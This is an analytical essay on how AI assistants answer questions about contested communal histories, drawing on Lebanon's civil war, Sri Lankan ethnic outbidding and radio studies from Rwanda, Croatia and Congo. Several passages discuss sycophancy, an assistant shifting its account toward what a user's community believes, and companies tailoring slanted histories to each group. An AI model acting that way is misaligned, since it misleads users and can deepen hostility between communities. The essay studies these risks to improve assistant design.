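# How language models should handle contested communal narratives in divided societies

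## Divided societies, communal narratives and the assistant's part

Lebanese people give incompatible answers about who started their civil war of 1975 to 1990, in which at least 150,000 people died. In The National's *Hopes linger to teach a unified version of divisive history*, an older article about Lebanese schools, the activist Gilbert Doumit says pupils in Christian areas learn that the Syrians or the Palestinians started it, while Shiite pupils learn that Israel or America did. That is one campaigner's rough summary, but a poll of 1,200 Lebanese in spring 2025 also found a deep split, over whether the Lebanese themselves were responsible. According to Arab News' *Lebanon's civil war anniversary poll* (2025), 40.7% called the conflict a Lebanese civil war and 38.5% called it a war for others "fought on our soil".

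Communities can also disagree about where the story begins. Arab News recounts two attacks in east Beirut on 13 April 1975, whose details remain in dispute. Palestinian gunmen killed four men outside a church. Later that day the Phalangists, a right-wing Christian party, took revenge by attacking a bus carrying Palestinians home from a rally, and more than 20 passengers died. Some people will find an answer incomplete if it starts with the bus attack, while others will think that starting with the church shooting excuses what happened to the passengers.

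People can now put this question to an AI assistant, a chat program such as ChatGPT or Google Gemini. These programs are built on large language models, which are systems trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. A user in Beirut might type the question in Lebanese Arabic, *min ballash el-harb bi Lebnen?*, and get a fluent reply within seconds. Whoever builds or configures the assistant has to decide what that reply should contain, and the same problem arises in many other countries.

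### The basic terms

In a divided society, ethnic, religious or sectarian groups organise most of politics, the media and social life. Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, has a three-member presidency made up of a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. The term describes institutions and habits and should not suggest that every citizen thinks as a member of a bloc. In the Lebanese poll, for instance, 63.3% favoured abolishing the sectarian political system.

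A communal narrative is a group's shared account of its past, including who wronged whom and what is still owed. Israelis remember 1948 as the year of independence, while Palestinians remember it as the Nakba, or catastrophe. In *Sociopsychological analysis of conflict-supporting narratives*, Bar-Tal, Oren and Nets-Zehngut (2014) argue that societies in long conflicts form narratives that explain and justify the conflict, and that these meet basic psychological needs. Bar-Tal and colleagues add that, to serve these purposes, the narratives tend to favour the in-group and to select, distort and simplify. A communal narrative can still contain a great deal that is true, because selection alone is enough to slant it.

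A grievance is a group's belief that it has suffered a wrong that nobody has put right. Sri Lankan Tamils, for instance, have a grievance about the university admission rules of the 1970s, which required them to score higher than Sinhalese applicants.

Competitive victimhood is the claim that one's own group has suffered more than its opponent. White South Africans in the study *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize* rated anti-White racism today about as high as the racism Black Africans faced under apartheid. The study suggests competitive victimhood as a possible explanation. People who believe this about their own group are less forgiving toward the other group and less likely to admit harm their side did, according to the research review in *Collective Victimhood and Ingroup Identity Jointly Shape Intergroup Relations*.

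In *Collective Victimhood and Responsibility Attributions*, Zahreddine, Licata and colleagues (2026) tested twice whether Lebanese Christians and Muslims all think this way about the war. In 2019 they gave 405 Lebanese residents eight short texts that covered the whole war and described violence by both Christian and Muslim factions. Participants then rated how far each group was a victim and how far it was responsible, including for triggering the war. They rated the two groups as victims to a similar degree, so there was no competitive victimhood. But participants strongly attached to their religious community held the other group and foreign powers more responsible than their own group.

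The second study, in 2020, had 338 participants, and each read about two massacres, one by their own side and one against it. For Muslims the massacre against their side was Black Saturday in 1975, and for Christians it was Damour in 1976. This time, the competitive pattern appeared when participants read about the massacre against their own side. After reading about Damour, Christians rated Christian victimhood at 8.18 out of 10 and Muslim victimhood at 4.43. After reading about Black Saturday, Muslims rated Muslim victimhood at 6.54 and Christian victimhood at 5.07. The gap was widest among the strongly religious. When strongly religious participants read about a massacre by their own side, they rated both groups as victims about equally, while less religious participants acknowledged more of the other side's suffering.

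Both samples came from social media, and at least four in five participants had a university degree, so neither sample represents the country. The findings are still relevant to the design of assistants. Whether a participant was Christian or Muslim mattered less than how strongly they identified with their religion and which event they had just read about. An assistant that inferred a user's views from a guess about their sect would often be wrong, but its choice of what to mention may matter a good deal.

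### How the accounts pass from one generation to the next

Lebanese people mostly learn about the war from family and friends. In the 2025 poll, 81.9% named them as a main source, while 44.8% named the media, 28.3% personal experience and 13.4% academic sources. A teacher told the newspaper Dawn that a Lebanese pupil "comes to class knowing the history of his country from his parents". Another said teachers avoid the subject because it is sensitive, especially in religiously mixed classes. According to the same article, many Lebanese call the war simply "the events".

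Schools do little to correct this. The International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ) reports that curricula leave out the war and recent history, so young people depend on the memories of relatives and neighbours while political factions compete for control of the record. In The Media Line's *50 Years On, Lebanon Lacks a Shared Narrative of Its Civil War*, a 28-year-old tour guide says that history at school ended with the French mandate in 1943. She had not learned about the war at home either, and became curious about it while walking to university past buildings with bullet holes.

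Researchers disagree about how much Lebanese schooling contributes to social division. *State of history teaching in private-run confessional schools in Lebanon* examined the seven major confessional schools and concluded that they taught their own versions of history. Saab (2025), in *History Education in Lebanon and the Borders of the Nation*, finds that the widely used textbooks have converged on one dominant narrative and are more standardised and censored than those of most liberal democracies. Both findings can be right, because a standard textbook that stops in the 1940s leaves the civil war to the teacher, and Doumit located the problem in the teaching.

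*Lebanon's Wars of Narrative* (Kayssi, 2025) describes each community as having its own heroes, martyrs and villains. In its account, many Christians honour Bashir Gemayel, who was assassinated in 1982, while Sunnis honour Rafiq al-Hariri, the Druze honour Kamal Joumblatt, and a majority of the Shia honour Hassan Nasrallah. One community's hero may have commanded the men another community fled. Television brings commemorations of these figures to a much wider audience, and several Lebanese channels belong to or side with a party, the best known being Hezbollah's Al-Manar. Parties competing for one group's support can also gain by taking more extreme positions than their rivals, which gives them a reason to make the group's narrative starker.

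Students in the Secular Club at the American University of Beirut hold a yearly "Civil War Week" to offer an alternative to the communal accounts, TIMEP (2026) reports. But the state has never produced its own account of the war. After 1990 it pardoned the combatants, and many militia leaders went into government. Lebanon24's *سلامة في إطلاق 50 الحرب* (2026) reports that in October 2026, at the launch of a project marking fifty years since the war began, a speaker was still calling for a unified narrative and promising a workshop on it. An assistant therefore has no official Lebanese account to rely on, and the user has probably heard a version of the war from family.

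### Why a private answer is different from a broadcast

A party channel broadcasts the same programme to everyone. Opponents can watch it, record it and rebut it, and most viewers know whose channel it is. An assistant's answer goes to one person, so members of the other group never see it and cannot object to it. Nobody outside the company can easily tell whether the assistant gives Christian and Shiite users different histories.

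The exchange is also interactive, so someone who dislikes the first answer can push back, rephrase, or ask only about the massacre their own family remembers. After a few turns, the assistant may be giving the family's version. The assistant also isn't visibly aligned with any side. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, warns that people may mistake a chatbot's reply for independent judgement when they cannot tell whose accounts shaped it.

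Privacy is also an advantage, because a young person can ask an assistant about subjects that a teacher avoids or that would start a quarrel at home. Participants in ICTJ's photo contest and exhibition for Lebanese aged 15 to 25 were curious about the war but lacked basic information about it. For some users, the assistant may be the first source other than a relative that they can question freely.

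### Where a slant can enter a language model

Nobody has to intend a communal slant for one to appear. It can enter at four points.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast number of web pages, books and other documents. What it learns about a war depends on who wrote about it, in which languages and how often. A community with a large, educated diaspora may have written far more than its neighbours, and governments and parties publish a great deal. Chupilkin found that the balance of three models' answers about the war in Ukraine shifts with the language of the question, and proposes that rival narratives spread through text in many languages, enter training data and reappear in answers. The study did not trace any narrative through training data, but it cites separate evidence that Chinese state-coordinated media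 appears in training datasets and that further pretraining on such material can shift a model's responses.

Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions, takes on a certain tone and declines some requests. The slant at this stage depends on the raters and their guidelines. If few raters know Lebanon, a smooth answer that repeats one community's version of events may score well because nobody recognises it as one community's version. Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user, which encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want.

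The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator (the organisation running the service) places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A newspaper or ministry could use one to require the phrase "the war of others" throughout, which would commit each answer to one side before the user asked anything.

With retrieval, the service searches for documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the text the model works from. Both the choice of sources and the user's wording affect what it finds. A search for "the events" may bring up different pages from a search for "the civil war", and a question that names a militia may bring up pages written by its admirers.

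An operator that builds on another company's model can rewrite the system prompt and choose the retrieval sources, but it cannot redo the pretraining and usually has limited control over post-training. It will therefore have to detect and work around part of any slant in the model.

Contested narratives are harder to handle in a low-resource dialect, a language variety with little written text available for training or testing models. Millions of people speak Lebanese Arabic, for example, but books, newspapers and official documents use Modern Standard Arabic, and much of the written dialect is in private messages, often in Latin letters. A model answering in Lebanese Arabic is therefore likely to draw its history mainly from standard Arabic, English and French text, and developers have less material for checking its answers.

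### How many people ask

The best current figures are on news use. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents worldwide used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was also above average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), so people with the firmest views are somewhat over-represented among those who use chatbots for news.

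Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The most common use is asking a follow-up question, which 42% of users report, and a third ask chatbots to judge whether a news source is reliable. Across 27 markets, only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through to the original source, which is somewhat under half of those users.

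There is little evidence for divided societies. The Reuters Institute traces much of the past year's growth to parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and to Southern and Eastern Europe, regions that contain many divided societies. But its survey can miss much of the population there. Reuters Institute's *Kenya* explains that the Kenyan sample consists mainly of English speakers aged 18 to 50 who are richer, more urban and better educated than the population. The sample therefore reveals little about Kenyans who would rather ask in Kikuyu or Dholuo. No comparable figure seems to exist for Lebanon. Surveys of news use also don't count people who ask about the past, so it is unknown how many people ask an assistant questions like the Lebanese one.

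### Three aims that can conflict

An answer has to be accurate about what the evidence supports and what remains in dispute. It also has to treat groups fairly, applying the same standard of proof and the same vocabulary to each, so that it doesn't call one side's killings "massacres" and the other's "clashes". And it should avoid harm between groups, above all by not making the user more hostile to the other community.

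Accuracy and fairness conflict when the evidence about an event mainly implicates one side. A model can treat groups equally without blaming them equally for every event, but a user whose side comes out worse may well see bias. An answer can also do harm even when every sentence in it is true. In the second Lebanese study, people who had just read about a single massacre of their own group rated that group as clearly the greater victim. The first study, which used an account of the whole war, found no such gap in victimhood ratings. The two studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a narrow, correct answer to a narrow question may do more harm than a broader answer, though the broader answer may look like an attempt to change the subject.

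Vagueness about contested narratives is tempting but risky. Lebanon tried something similar after its civil war, with an amnesty under the motto "no victor, no vanquished". Zahreddine and colleagues argue that this prevented a national narrative from emerging and left separate communal memories that still feed sectarian tension. Composing one agreed story is also risky. IFIT's *Fractured Stories, Fragmented Societies* (2025) warns that forcing a unifying narrative often fails, and recommends adding complexity to the stories people already tell.

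Acknowledging real suffering looks more promising, since it need not make an answer less accurate. *Appeals to shared suffering in the context of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* describes earlier research in which Palestinians and Israeli Jews said they were more willing to reconcile after being reassured that others recognised their group's claim to victim status. An assistant can offer that recognition to anyone who asks, but it does so one user at a time. If each user hears only about their own dead, the assistant could reinforce every community's belief that it suffered most.

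## How party competition rewards the more extreme account

Outbidding is competition in which rivals for one group's support take ever more extreme positions on its behalf. Two books shaped the theory. In *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), Rabushka and Shepsle built a formal model to explain why democracy so often failed in newly independent countries with several ethnic groups. Donald Horowitz's *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) gave the idea a more psychological basis. The theory matters to assistant developers because it explains why many accounts in circulation are more one-sided than the evidence, and because companies competing for users might face a similar incentive.

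### The model and its assumptions

Rabushka and Shepsle describe a society in which groups organise separately and one issue dominates politics. They assume that members of a group want the same thing, that the groups want opposite things, and that everyone agrees on where the lines of conflict lie. They also assume intense preferences, meaning that people see little value in compromise. Under majority rule, a group with more than half the votes can then win without support from other groups.

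Horowitz's version relies less on calculation. People judge their own group's worth by comparing it with its rivals, and voting for the group's party comes close to declaring oneself a member of the group. Such a party can hardly win votes from the other group, so its main threat is another party from its own side, which can gain support if the first party makes any concession to the other group. DeVotta (2005), in *From ethnic outbidding to ethnic conflict*, calls the result an "auction-like process". He also cites Horowitz's warning that when several parties compete within each group, the distance between the groups can grow until it leads to violence or secession.

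In an invented example, group A has 60 voters and group B has 40. Policies range from 0, which gives A everything it wants, to 10, which gives B everything it wants. A policy at point x is worth (1 − x/10)² to each A voter and (x/10)² to each B voter. Squaring represents intense preferences because it makes the value drop steeply as soon as policy moves away from a voter's preferred end.

| What a party offers | Value to an A voter | Value to a B voter |
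|---|---|---|
| Compromise at 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Even chance of 0 or 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy at 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Policy at 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Policy at 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A party that wants votes from both groups does better by being vague than by offering the compromise at 5. Suppose voters think the vague party is equally likely to deliver 0 or 10 once in office. A and B voters then each expect half of 1 plus half of 0, which is 0.5. All 100 voters prefer this gamble to the compromise. *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, Shepsle's article from the same year as the book, also treats a vague platform as a lottery over definite positions.

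Now an ambitious A politician leaves the vague coalition and offers a policy at 2. That is worth 0.64 to A voters, so all 60 switch and the politician wins. Any offer below about 2.9 would have been enough. The winner no longer needs B's votes, but a rival from A can take the same 60 voters by offering 1, and somebody else can then offer 0. B's politics also becomes more extreme, although B cannot win, because a B politician can promise 10 outright instead of an even chance of it, and the coalition is left with no voters.

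The assumption of intense preferences is the most doubtful one, since voters may not like gambles of this kind, but it matters less here than it seems to. Suppose A voters valued compromise highly, so that a policy at x was worth 1 − (x/10)² to them. The compromise at 5 would be worth 0.75 and would beat the vague platform, but the policy at 2 would be worth 0.96 and would still win. Intense preferences explain why the vague coalition forms, but the spiral needs only a majority whose members all want the same end of the line and vote on that issue alone.

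Positions on the line could also represent versions of history. For a Lebanese party, 0 might be the claim that the other community started the war and its own fighters only defended their homes. A rival in the same community could easily attack a leader who admitted that those fighters had also massacred civilians. Rabushka and Shepsle did not model this, but history and policy are often hard to separate. In *Democracy in Divided Societies* (1993), Horowitz describes how people who believe their ancestors arrived first demand political priority over those they regard as immigrants. One of his examples is the claim that Sri Lanka's Tamils really belong to South India.

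### Sri Lanka in 1956

Ceylon, renamed Sri Lanka in 1972, became independent in 1948. About 70% of its people were Sinhalese, and its largest minority was Tamil. English remained the official language, although only about one person in ten could speak it. Even police complaints and court cases were in English, according to DeVotta's *Majoritarian Politics in Sri Lanka* (Global Centre for Pluralism, 2017). A popular movement called for *swabasha*, or "self-language", instead. Rabushka and Shepsle treat this slogan as a real example of the vague platform in their model. Sinhalese supporters could take it to mean Sinhala, while Tamils could take it to mean both Sinhala and Tamil.

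Sinhalese voters had an economic grievance. Missionaries had opened a disproportionate number of their English-teaching schools in the Tamil north, and Tamils held about 30% of civil service posts although the Sinhalese outnumbered them six to one. If Sinhala became the only official language, many of those jobs would open to people educated in Sinhala. The Sinhalese also had reasons to think of themselves as a minority. Rabushka and Shepsle report estimates of five to six million Sinhala speakers, all in Ceylon, and 40 to 50 million Tamil speakers, most of them across the strait in South India.

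A communal narrative made the grievance over office jobs part of a sacred history. According to the *Mahavamsa*, a chronicle that Buddhist monks probably first compiled around the sixth century, the Buddha chose the Sinhalese to preserve his teachings on the island. In 1956, when Buddhists commemorated 2,500 years since the Buddha's death, nationalists used the anniversary to present the Sinhala language and Buddhism as a single cause.

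S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike made the first big bid. He had left the governing United National Party (UNP) in 1951, after realising he would not succeed its leader, and founded the Sri Lanka Freedom Party. His party campaigned for equal status for Sinhala and Tamil in 1952, but for the 1956 election he switched to Sinhala only. He promised to make the change within 24 hours of taking office, according to DeVotta, or 48 hours, according to Rabushka and Shepsle.

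The UNP soon adopted Sinhala-only as well. But it wanted two to three years to make the change, its prime minister hinted that English would keep some role, and it told Tamils that they could keep using their language in the north and east. Bandaranaike's coalition argued that a party making these concessions could not be trusted on the issue. The coalition won 51 of the 95 seats, and the UNP kept eight.

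Parliament passed the Official Language Act that June, and Sinhalese mobs attacked Tamils protesting peacefully outside. Bandaranaike then tried to back down. In July 1957 he and the leader of the Tamil Federal Party, S. J. V. Chelvanayakam, agreed to recognise Tamil as a minority language and set up regional councils. The UNP had supported equal status for the two languages until almost the end of the 1956 campaign, but it now opposed the pact. Tamil politicians outside the Federal Party attacked it from the opposite direction. One compared its terms to a "local version of apartheid", and another called the Tamils who favoured it cowards. After anti-Tamil riots in 1958, Bandaranaike tore up a copy of the pact in front of cheering monks.

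DeVotta thinks most of the Sinhalese politicians involved were hardly racists and mainly wanted office. Bandaranaike told an interviewer that he had never found anything that excited people quite as much as the language issue. DeVotta puts more weight on the political structure than on anyone's prejudice. The constitution had no bill of rights, and Sinhalese politicians held almost 80% of the seats in parliament. Parliament had helped create that majority by passing citizenship laws in 1948 and 1949 that excluded most Indian Tamils, whose families had come to work on the tea estates. Indian Tamils won seven seats in 1947 and none in 1952, while the number of Sinhalese members rose from 69 to 74.

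A separatist civil war later killed more than 100,000 people. In *Blowback*, DeVotta (2004) traces the conflict to the bidding over language, and he gives language more weight than most other scholars do. In a 2005 article, he argues against the view that the language laws had nothing to do with Tamil separatism. The bids are documented, but scholars still dispute how much they contributed to the war.

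Sri Lanka's later elections also show that the spiral can stop. Bandaranaike's widow, Sirimavo, led the Freedom Party to victory in 1960, but by 1965 the economy was stagnating and her opponents could campaign on corruption and her increasingly dictatorial rule. The UNP won the most seats and governed with Tamil support, and a Tamil joined the cabinet for the first time since 1956. In opposition, the Freedom Party returned to communal themes, and in 1970 it won 90 seats to the UNP's 17. Rabushka and Shepsle read this as a victory for ethnic extremism, although the UNP won slightly more votes that year. They argue more broadly that outbidding works when voters care most about the ethnic issue, which gives an opposition party a reason to revive it.

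### Parties that moved towards the centre

In *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability* (2005), Kanchan Chandra objected to the single line. People usually have several ethnic identities, she argued, and institutions affect how many of them matter in politics. An Indian voter may be a Hindu, a member of a low caste and a Tamil speaker. A party that makes an extreme bid for Hindu votes may lose voters for whom caste or language matters more, so its majority can break up. Her main evidence was that ethnic parties in India had moved towards the centre after taking extreme positions. The best-known of them, the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), rose on a campaign to build a temple at Ayodhya on the site of a mosque, which a crowd demolished in 1992. At the end of the 1990s, the party set aside that demand and its plan to end the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir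 so that it could govern in coalition.

India's record since then is less reassuring. The BJP won a majority of its own in 2014 and a larger one in 2019. In 2019 its government also ended Kashmir's special status and passed a law that gave non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries an easier path to citizenship. Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the Ayodhya temple in January 2024. A few months later the party lost its majority and again needed allies to govern. It even lost the constituency that contains Ayodhya to a candidate from the Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy. Caste can evidently still divide the Hindu vote, as Chandra argued. But the BJP seems to have moderated only while it needed coalition partners, and it returned to its old demands when it could govern without them.

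Another objection, from Northern Ireland, is that parties that look extreme may not be outbidding anyone. Unionists, mostly Protestant, want to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. In the 2000s many voters left the moderate parties for the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and Sinn Féin, as the theory predicts. But *Extremist outbidding in ethnic party systems is not inevitable* (Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary, 2009) found that the two communities' attitudes on the main political issues had moved closer together.

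Mitchell and colleagues call the DUP and Sinn Féin "ethnic tribune" parties. Many of their voters wanted peace, prosperity and, increasingly, shared government, but they also wanted the strongest voice for their own side. The parties could therefore bargain over resources while refusing to give way on identity. Mitchell and colleagues credit the power-sharing institutions with encouraging this mixture. Where both communities are sure of a place in government, a voter can choose the toughest negotiator without voting for a breakdown.

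The power-sharing government still broke down from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024. The second time, the DUP boycotted it over trade checks introduced after Brexit, while a smaller, harder-line unionist party accused the DUP of weakness. That looks much more like ordinary outbidding, so the 2009 findings may reflect a favourable period.

Even if the most hopeful version of the tribune argument is right, it gives little reason to expect parties to moderate their accounts of history. Accounts of who wronged whom are part of a group's identity, and Mitchell and colleagues found these parties least willing to compromise on identity. Two parties could run a health service together and still tell incompatible stories about the conflict.

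### When extreme positions win votes

The Sri Lankan case suggests that outbidding works best when an ethnic grievance is also an economic one. McGauvran and Stewart (2021), in *Turning discontent into votes*, tested this idea in Europe. They began with 124 ethnic parties in 22 countries. Experts had rated the parties' positions on ethnonationalism, territorial autonomy and cultural autonomy in 2011 and 2017. McGauvran and Stewart converted each rating into a distance from the centre, from 0 to 5, and compared changes in that distance with changes in economic inequality between ethnic groups. Parties tended to become more extreme where inequality had grown, and most became more moderate where it had fallen.

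McGauvran and Stewart studied more than 600 mayoral candidates from Hungarian or German minority parties in Romania and Slovakia, each of whom faced at least one other ethnic-party candidate. Candidates from more extreme parties did better where inequality between groups was higher. In such places, a party with a strong ethnic message can appeal to the same voters on both identity and economic grounds.

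The European comparison is weaker evidence than its 124 parties suggest, because inequality varied by country, leaving only 22 separate cases of rising or falling inequality. A third factor, such as a recession, could also have affected both inequality and party positions. The study measured where parties stood but did not observe whether any of them had moved in response to a rival. Strategy also varies from place to place, even among parties of one minority in one country. *Between Conflict and Cooperation* (Spáč and Zagrapan, 2025) examined how Hungarian parties fielded candidates for mayor in 4,461 contests across Slovakia and found that the make-up of the local population was essential to explaining their tactics.

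### Whether assistants could face the same incentive

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI assistants outbid one another, so the rest of this argument is inference. Suppose two companies compete for users in one Lebanese community, perhaps by supplying assistants to newspapers that its members read. When a user asks "Who started the war in Lebanon?", one assistant describes the roles of several Lebanese factions, Palestinian groups and foreign governments, while the other blames only the community's opponents. If users prefer the second answer and switch to that assistant, the first company has the same reason to follow its rival as the UNP had in 1956.

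This would require users to notice the difference and care enough to switch. Most people probably choose an assistant for its price or its help with work, and few will compare two answers about 1975. The risk looks greater for an assistant sold specifically to one community, because loyalty to that community's account may be its main attraction.

A single company could produce much the same result, even without a rival, by tailoring its answers. Suppose the values in the example above measure how much the 60 A users and 40 B users approve of an answer. If everyone gets the same answer at 5, average approval is 0.25. If A users get an answer at 0 and B users get one at 10, average approval is 1. A party would struggle to do this because both groups can hear its speeches, but an assistant's answers are private. Sycophancy, which researchers have measured directly, can have the same effect even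 if the company doesn't intend it.

A company that gives all groups the same answer has a different incentive, which depends on what it tries to maximise. Suppose users leave when their approval falls below 0.2. An answer at 5 keeps all 100 users, while an answer at 0 keeps only the 60 in group A, so a company that wants to keep its users will stay near the middle. But a company that wants the highest average approval will side with A, because that gives an average of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the middle answer. Giving everyone the same answer therefore protects the minority only if the company loses something by offending it. The middle answer is also not necessarily accurate. When the evidence about a massacre clearly implicates one side, an answer halfway between the two communal accounts creates a false balance.

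An experiment could show whether the incentive exists. Researchers would randomly give members of one community answers that matched in length and tone but differed in how much they favoured that community. They would then record which answers people rated highly and which assistant they used again. If users did not prefer the slanted answers, companies would have little to gain from outbidding one another.

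Detecting outbidding in a real market would take longer. Researchers could put the same questions to competing assistants every month and date the answers. They would look for an assistant that moved towards a community's account soon after a competitor did so or a new competitor entered the market. As a control, they would also need to ask about history that nobody in the country disputes, since a new version of a model can change all its answers at once. Pairs of prompts that differ only in a sign of the user's community would test whether assistants tailor their answers to that community.

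The most direct evidence of outbidding would be company records showing that staff changed a system prompt or training target because users in one community were leaving for a more partisan rival. A slanted answer alone would not show outbidding, because training data can produce a slant without competition.

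## What radio, social media and chatbots do to relations between groups

Studies of radio provide the best evidence that one-sided accounts can change how people treat another group. Hills and forests block the signal to some villages, and which villages lose it has little to do with politics, so researchers can compare villages that could hear a station with similar ones that could not. Trials with chatbots are newer, and many measured opinions only minutes after a single conversation.

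### Broadcasts that made hostility worse

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on air in Rwanda in July 1993. Members of the extremist Hutu Power movement had set it up, and it quickly became the country's most popular station. During the genocide of April to July 1994, in which at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority died, its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches and described killing them as self-defence. They also made clear that the new government would not punish anyone who took part.

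*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) modelled how radio waves cross hilly ground to work out how much of each village could receive RTLM. It then compared reception with the number of people from each village whom courts later prosecuted. In total, about 77,000 people were prosecuted for organised violence, mainly in militias, and 432,000 for less organised attacks. Participation was 12–13% higher for each extra standard deviation of coverage (a measure of how much coverage varied between villages). The study estimates that the station accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of all participation. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference.

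By the same estimate, about 6,000 additional people joined militias because of broadcasts received in their own village, and 16,000 because of broadcasts received in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few influential people, who then recruited others face to face.

The political scientist Scott Straus, who also interviewed perpetrators, gave radio a smaller role. He concluded that RTLM directly instigated only a limited number of acts and mattered more for spurring on key individuals and coordinating elites. He also argued that its messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), commenting on an early draft of the radio study, notes that this kind of estimate cannot disprove his argument. Extremists had just seized power and militias were already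 killing in the country where all the villages were located, so the comparison shows what radio added to a genocide, not what it would do in peacetime. The 51,000 are people prosecuted, not victims, and the estimate depends on the assumption that courts worked much the same way in villages with good and bad reception.

Nationalist radio can also affect people it was not meant for. Serbs and Croats fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and over the next decade Serbian public radio kept promoting Serbian nationalism to listeners in Serbia. Its signal also reached some villages in Croatia, where people understand Serbian easily. In *Cross-border media and nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011) checked reception in 139 Croatian villages with an ordinary receiver. Where Serbian radio was available, 78% of people in a street survey said they listened at least occasionally. Many tuned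 in for the music, including songs by popular Yugoslav-era singers that Croatia restricted in public places.

Croatian villages that could receive Serbian public radio gave more votes to extreme nationalist parties in 2007 and were more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the village centre. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the radio changed the votes of 3–4% of the people exposed to it, which is lower than most estimates for broadcasts meant to persuade their audience. The results for the 2011 election were similar, but there was little sign of an effect in 2003, for which the data were poorer. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect. In a laboratory experiment, Croats expressed more hostility to Serbs after hearing Serbian public radio than after hearing other stations. The war had hit this region particularly hard, so listeners elsewhere might react less strongly.

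This lesson also applies to assistants. A Lebanese newspaper might configure an assistant to suit its own community, but it cannot control who else uses the assistant or sees a screenshot. People may also come for help with homework or recipes and encounter the newspaper's version of the war, much as the Croatian listeners came for the songs. The Rwandan lesson applies less well because assistants answer people privately. When a popular station broadcasts to a whole village that killing will go unpunished, everyone knows that the neighbours heard it too. Private answers don't create that shared knowledge, but they could still spread through a few influential users, such as teachers or preachers who repeat them.

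### Broadcasts meant to repair relations

Paluck (2009), in *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media*, spent a year testing a radio soap opera in Rwanda. The drama was set in two fictional communities and had messages about reducing prejudice and violence and recovering from trauma. A control group listened to a soap opera about health. The reconciliation drama changed listeners' behaviour and their views of what other people considered normal, on matters including intermarriage, trust, cooperation and open dissent. But it did little to change their personal beliefs. For instance, a listener might still have disliked the idea of a Hutu marrying a Tutsi but come to think that the neighbours would accept it.

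Paluck found signs that the drama worked partly through group discussion and emotion. An assistant would find that result hard to reproduce, because someone alone with a phone does not see how the neighbours react. It can report what other people think, such as the majority who favoured abolishing the sectarian system in the 2025 Lebanese poll, but it is not known whether such a figure would change a user's sense of what is normal.

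Encouraging discussion can also worsen relations between groups. In *Is it better not to talk?* (2010), Paluck studied a talk show in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo that encouraged listeners to discuss conflict between groups and consider the other side's point of view. All the broadcast regions aired a soap opera, and a random half also aired the talk show. After a year, the talk show's listeners discussed more than those who had only the soap opera, but they were also more intolerant, more mindful of grievances and less likely to help members of communities they disliked. One possible explanation is group polarisation, in which people who already agree become more extreme as they talk.

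Chat assistants often end an answer by inviting the user to say more. After a question about the Lebanese war, asking "How did your family experience it?" may sound considerate, but it encourages the user to dwell on a grievance. The comparison with Congo is loose, because an assistant has no grievances of its own to add. A sycophantic one could still agree with everything the user said, which might have much the same effect as talking with like-minded neighbours. It seems safer to let users bring up their family's history themselves.

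Another Congolese study found benefits and harms in the same programme. Bilali and Vollhardt (2015), in *Do mass media interventions effectively promote peace in contexts of ongoing violence?*, studied the effects of a radio drama on 1,522 people in North and South Kivu. They used priming, bringing the drama to mind before asking questions. Priming made people more aware that other groups had suffered too, and less inclined to see their own group as the only victim. It also reduced the social distance they wanted from other groups. But it increased support for conforming to leaders and weakened the belief that discussion between groups could solve problems.

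Priming shows what a drama brings to mind but gives little evidence about whether months of listening change anyone. The results still suggest that measuring only competitive victimhood could miss side effects. Bilali and Vollhardt also discuss why methods that work after violence may work less well while it continues, which could help explain why discussion seemed useful in Rwanda and harmful in Congo. Lebanon doesn't fully match either case, because it has had more fighting and political assassinations since its civil war.

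### When the government runs the reconciliation

Since the genocide, Rwanda's government has used the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, to promote a single national identity. To find out whether this worked, Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, tested 438 people in 52 villages, again comparing those who had reception with those who didn't because hills blocked the signal. The government typically forbids researchers to ask people their ethnicity, so they counted anyone eligible for a genocide survivors' fund as Tutsi.

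Participants first tried to remember which of several Hutu and Tutsi men had made which statement. If they confused men of the same ethnicity with each other but seldom confused a Hutu with a Tutsi, they were sorting the men by ethnicity. Participants in villages with radio reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to sort the men this way. They were also 15.6 points more likely to choose someone from the other group as a partner for a face-to-face task. In a private trust game, in which people decide how much money to risk on a partner, they offered members of the other group 47% more.

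Critics suspect that Rwandans are only pretending to get along. Thomson, one of these critics, calls the visible changes "ritualized dissimulation and strategic compliance". The suspicion is reasonable because the law makes "genocide ideology" a crime, the ruling party has informants in villages, and people who seem prejudiced may lose access to services or go to prison. Blouin and Mukand tested it by having some participants play the trust game in public. In areas Radio Rwanda did not reach, public offers were over 25% higher than private ones, which suggests that people there were pretending. Public and private offers were very similar where the station did reach, so the change in attitudes may be real. Still, people who live under surveillance may not fully believe a researcher who promises them privacy.

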